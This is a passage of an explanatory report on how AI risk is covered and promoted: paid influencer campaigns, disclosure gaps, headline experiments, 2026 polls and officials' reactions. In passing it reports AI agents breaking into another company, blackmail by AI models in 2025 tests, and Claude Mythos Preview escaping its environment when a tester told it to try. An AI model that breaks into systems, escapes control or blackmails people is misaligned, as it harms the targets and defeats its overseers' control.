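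A marketing agency offered creators the work and gave them sample lines. One line, beginning "I just learned", was that China might get "personal data from me and my kids". This wording makes a commissioned message sound like a parent's own discovery. In a similar post, Uche Madson, who makes videos about motherhood, told 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI was important. The campaign started with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle, then also sought political commentators and business figures.

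The Tech Oversight Project overstated its case when it presented these findings. It called the advertisements "undisclosed", but WIRED reported that both creators it named had labeled their posts as ads. They did hide the sponsor. The press release's headline also names OpenAI as a funder, while Transformer's list of donors names OpenAI's president and his wife, whose donation isn't the same as one from the company. Readers may still reasonably care about both the hidden sponsor and the couple's donation.

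**Urban Legend.** Philip Dowdell, who wrote the Model Republic investigation, found the campaigns by following links in posts on X. Many of the links went through the same intermediate web address, which recorded the creator and the campaign. Some of the final addresses named Urban Legend as the source of the visit. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts that used this intermediate address, most of them unrelated to AI, and at least two dozen campaigns about AI. He concluded that more than 80 influencers had "likely" been paid for them.

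This is strong evidence that Urban Legend tracked the links, but weaker evidence of who paid for any particular campaign. Urban Legend declined to comment. Several campaigns attacked OpenAI and Anthropic for being too left-wing, so the campaigns didn't simply pit industry against critics. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI.

Paying creators by the click gives them the same incentive as a headline test, but more directly. A creator earns nothing by describing an article so fully that nobody needs to open it, and may earn more by writing that "doomers" are about to ruin the country, even if the article is milder.

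**ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute.** Safety groups turned to creators because their own videos reached few people. ControlAI's channel got just over 8,000 views across all its videos in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode it sponsored on the popular science channel SciShow got 1.8 million. These figures mostly show that a group can reach more people through a creator's existing audience. We can't tell from them how many viewers believed the message or would have watched a calmer video on the same channel.

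One of the sponsored videos was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which combines the old clickbait formula of a secret trick with a threat to the viewer's life. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, advised creators at an event in Berkeley to drop the field's technical terms because "No one will understand you". That is sensible advice for teaching, but qualifiers are often technical too, and a creator who removes everything unfamiliar may also remove the conditions of a test.

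The event marked the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for experienced creators. Fellows had to devote 60% of their posts during the program to AI's effects on society, such as job losses or catastrophe. That requirement left them more freedom than a script would, but it still changed what their followers heard about. A funding request on Manifund, a grant-funding website, promises videos on the threat of extinction that will point viewers to actions such as contacting lawmakers. It also promises not to exaggerate AI's water use "for rhetorical effect".

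A creator who takes money may still be sincere. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us" and had interviewed people with different views on his own channel. The creators in Build American AI's campaign may also believe that America should lead in AI. But the payment affects how often an audience hears the opinion, and viewers who hear it in several places may mistake one organization's spending for independent agreement.

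### What viewers learn about the payment

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that no US federal regulation required influencers to disclose payments for political support on social media, and that only a few states had such rules. Some creators said campaigns had asked them to hide the payments. In most cases, viewers could discover a payment only by searching the candidate's financial reports, which often obscured it.

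Even where disclosure rules exist, enforcement can be light. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) notes that California regulators investigated undisclosed posts by influencers paid by a candidate for governor, then closed the case without fines. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reports that 35% of the TikTok influencers in an undercover test agreed to promote candidates without disclosing the payment. These cases concerned elections, but groups campaigning over AI can hire from the same pool of creators.

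Financial reports are even less useful when the sponsor is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Safety advocates have this problem too. Transformer points out that Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic. Viewers who see only the label "ad" know that someone paid for the post, but to judge a claim about AI, they also need to know whether the money came from a company selling it, one of that company's rivals, or a group trying to restrict it.

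## What the coverage does to public opinion and policy

Distorted coverage does more harm if it changes what people believe or what governments do. Researchers can study the effect on beliefs by showing different headlines to different people and questioning them afterwards. The evidence on policy is much weaker because researchers can't run similar experiments on governments.

### An experiment with extinction headlines

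Jones and other critics argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's survival. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not style. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various harms, or to be capable of causing them.

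The extinction headlines raised ratings for catastrophic harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up by one point. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could have been due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had listed in advance. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

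Concern about present harms did not fall consistently, and in the first experiment the extinction headlines slightly raised it. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after the same allowance. The drop disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Based on the published figures, the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

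Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Extinction would be far worse than biased hiring, so many participants may not have taken the catastrophic scenarios literally.

The University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, said the extinction texts "amplified fears", but the main questions were about what AI might do, not how frightened people felt. The paper's title also makes a stronger claim than its text, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes said more cautiously in the announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

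These results undercut the claim that people who read about extinction stop worrying about bias or jobs. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they don't show whether talk of extinction affects which problems institutions discuss, fund and regulate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps that each need evidence. For instance, critics who say that talk of extinction attracts investment would have to rule out the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear.

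The experiments also do not refute the complaint that alarming headlines mislead. Reading five such headlines changed what participants thought AI could do, at least while they answered the questions. Months of them might have a larger effect, or readers might get used to them. Participants also saw only one kind of story, whereas in a newspaper an article about extinction takes space from other coverage.

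### The polls of autumn 2026

Most Americans were worried about AI by the autumn of 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken from September 24 to 28, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

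Earlier polls had found much the same level of worry, so the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation earlier that month probably doesn't explain it, although Quinnipiac's release opens by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that 63% held that view in February. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53% in September.

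*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) makes a strong case that the worry is real. Roser compared five surveys, including only those that recruited people at random, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, however the pollsters worded the question. The comparison is no better evidence about September, though, because four of the surveys took place before then.

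Longer-term polling trends are mixed. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share saying yes rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the next summer, when news about ChatGPT surged but many people were also trying it themselves. It then stayed between 50% and 52% through the blackmail headlines of 2025 and the Mythos headlines of April 2026. Answers to other questions changed more. Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure rose 11 points in the year to March 2026, while Gallup's figure on a similar question fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and then rose to 39%.

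None of these polls can show that coverage caused the worry, because they have no comparison group that missed the news. Even a sharp rise in September would have been hard to interpret, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company that summer, and people frightened by accurate reports of the attack would have been responding to the event itself.

Alarming coverage alone doesn't easily explain why liberals have become more worried about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry has grown from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Yet Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets were the ones that wrote about AI wiping out humanity from 2022 to 2024. If reading such stories were the main cause, conservatives'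 worry should have grown at least as much. Party politics may explain more, since a Republican president has championed the industry.

Differences between countries fit somewhat better with the idea that coverage affects public opinion. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. Piper and Pearman found that newspapers outside North America were also less negative about AI than those within it. But journalists may be reflecting their readers' views, and a country's economy or government could influence both coverage and opinion.

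Poll results also lose their qualifiers when they become headlines. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and someone can worry about an outcome without expecting it. In a June survey of 3,008 registered voters, only 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% of all voters placed AI among their top two issues. Jain (2026) presented this survey under the headline "25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care", although a voter who ranks AI third, behind prices and health care, presumably still cares about it.

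The low ranking may help explain why some campaigners have lost faith in talk of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that such talk hasn't produced lasting public pressure and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, so they have a practical interest in finding out what persuades people, but also a stake in the approach they recommend.

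### What people think current AI can do

Worry is a poor measure of whether coverage has misinformed people, because a well-informed person can be worried or calm. Beliefs about what AI can do are a better measure, but surveys measure them less often.

In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American adults to compare AI's thinking with that of the average person. A third said AI was better, 29% said it was worse and 25% saw no difference. For questions that need factual knowledge, 44% favored AI and 18% favored people. More respondents also favored AI for complex reasoning (33% to 28%), but more favored people for creativity (37% to 25%).

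Two months before this poll, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that mathematicians had believed since the 1940s. The 28% who thought AI reasoned worse than people were therefore underrating the best models, at least in mathematics. But the question didn't name a model, and they may have been right about a free chatbot they had tried. There is also no agreed measure of "thinking". YouGov also asked about famous people, and 52% said AI thought better than Donald Trump, which probably reflects their views of Trump more than their views of AI. The respondents came from a panel that anyone can join, the kind of sample Roser excluded as unreliable.

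*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalyzed data on 2,301 American adults from an August 2025 Searchlight Institute survey on how chatbots work. It found that 86% knew chatbots write text and answer questions, but 45% thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. People who believe either will probably underrate AI, because a database can't prove a new theorem. They might also trust a chatbot's factual claims too much, since they would expect it to copy answers rather than make them up.

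These mistakes don't have to come from the news. In the Searchlight survey, 42% of respondents had never used a chatbot, and after decades of using search engines, people are used to computers looking things up. YouGov found that people who use AI a lot rate its abilities more highly. Experience may correct low expectations, or people with high expectations may use AI more.

Little research can separate these influences. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, of which only 12.4% used survey experiments and 3.2% analyzed news coverage. An experiment could give some people a published story about a system card and others the same story with its qualifiers restored, then ask both groups what the model had done. The difference in wrong answers would directly measure how much omitting the qualifiers misleads readers.

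### How officials responded

In April 2026, officials held meetings and sent letters about bank security within days of the first stories about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills. The timing suggests the stories prompted them, but some officials could get better information than newspaper readers. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model, so British ministers could ask their own staff what it had done. A regulator without such contacts had to rely on Anthropic's documents or the press.

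It matters whether an official acted on a briefing or on press coverage, because an official who acts on a briefing would probably have acted whatever the headlines said. Dates help to tell the two apart, since a briefing held before the first story can't be a reaction to it. Mistakes can help too. A letter that described Mythos as having escaped on its own initiative would suggest that the writer relied on press coverage, because according to the system card, a tester told it to try. A warning limited to small, poorly defended networks would be closer to the institute's report.

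Politicians reacted in opposite ways to the same news. On September 14, six days after Coxon's resignation, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two days later, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, saying he wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a thorough testing system. The New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety on October 5.

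Trump resists slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. That advantage would hardly matter if the technology didn't work, so his position differs from the denial that Morris describes. He also wasn't simply following his party's voters, since 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. News coverage can put a subject in front of politicians within days, but their response seems to depend heavily on what they already wanted.

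### The cost of being wrong

If the alarm is wrong, people may fear and reject useful technology. Morris worries that talk of doom could turn the public against safe uses of AI in medicine and computer security. She also warns of violence, citing a person who attacked Sam Altman's home and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters in early 2026. Governments and companies may also spend money on the wrong danger, such as an escaped AI, when the more likely threat is criminals using an obedient one.

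People who wrongly dismiss the warnings fail to prepare for what AI can do. A bank that regards warnings about AI hacking as marketing may leave flaws in its software until someone exploits them. A government that expects AI to fail has little reason to plan for job losses or to hire people who can test new models.

Whether overstating or understating a risk does more harm depends on the decision. Suppose a $1 million software repair would prevent an attack costing a bank $50 million. The repair is worth making if the chance of an attack is above 2%. If the true chance is 10%, a news story that makes it seem like 50% does no harm to this decision, but one that makes it seem like 1% would lead the bank to skip the repair. Now suppose the only protection is to shut down a service at a cost of $20 million. That is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40%, so the story suggesting 50% would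 lead the bank to waste the money, and the one suggesting 1% would do no harm.
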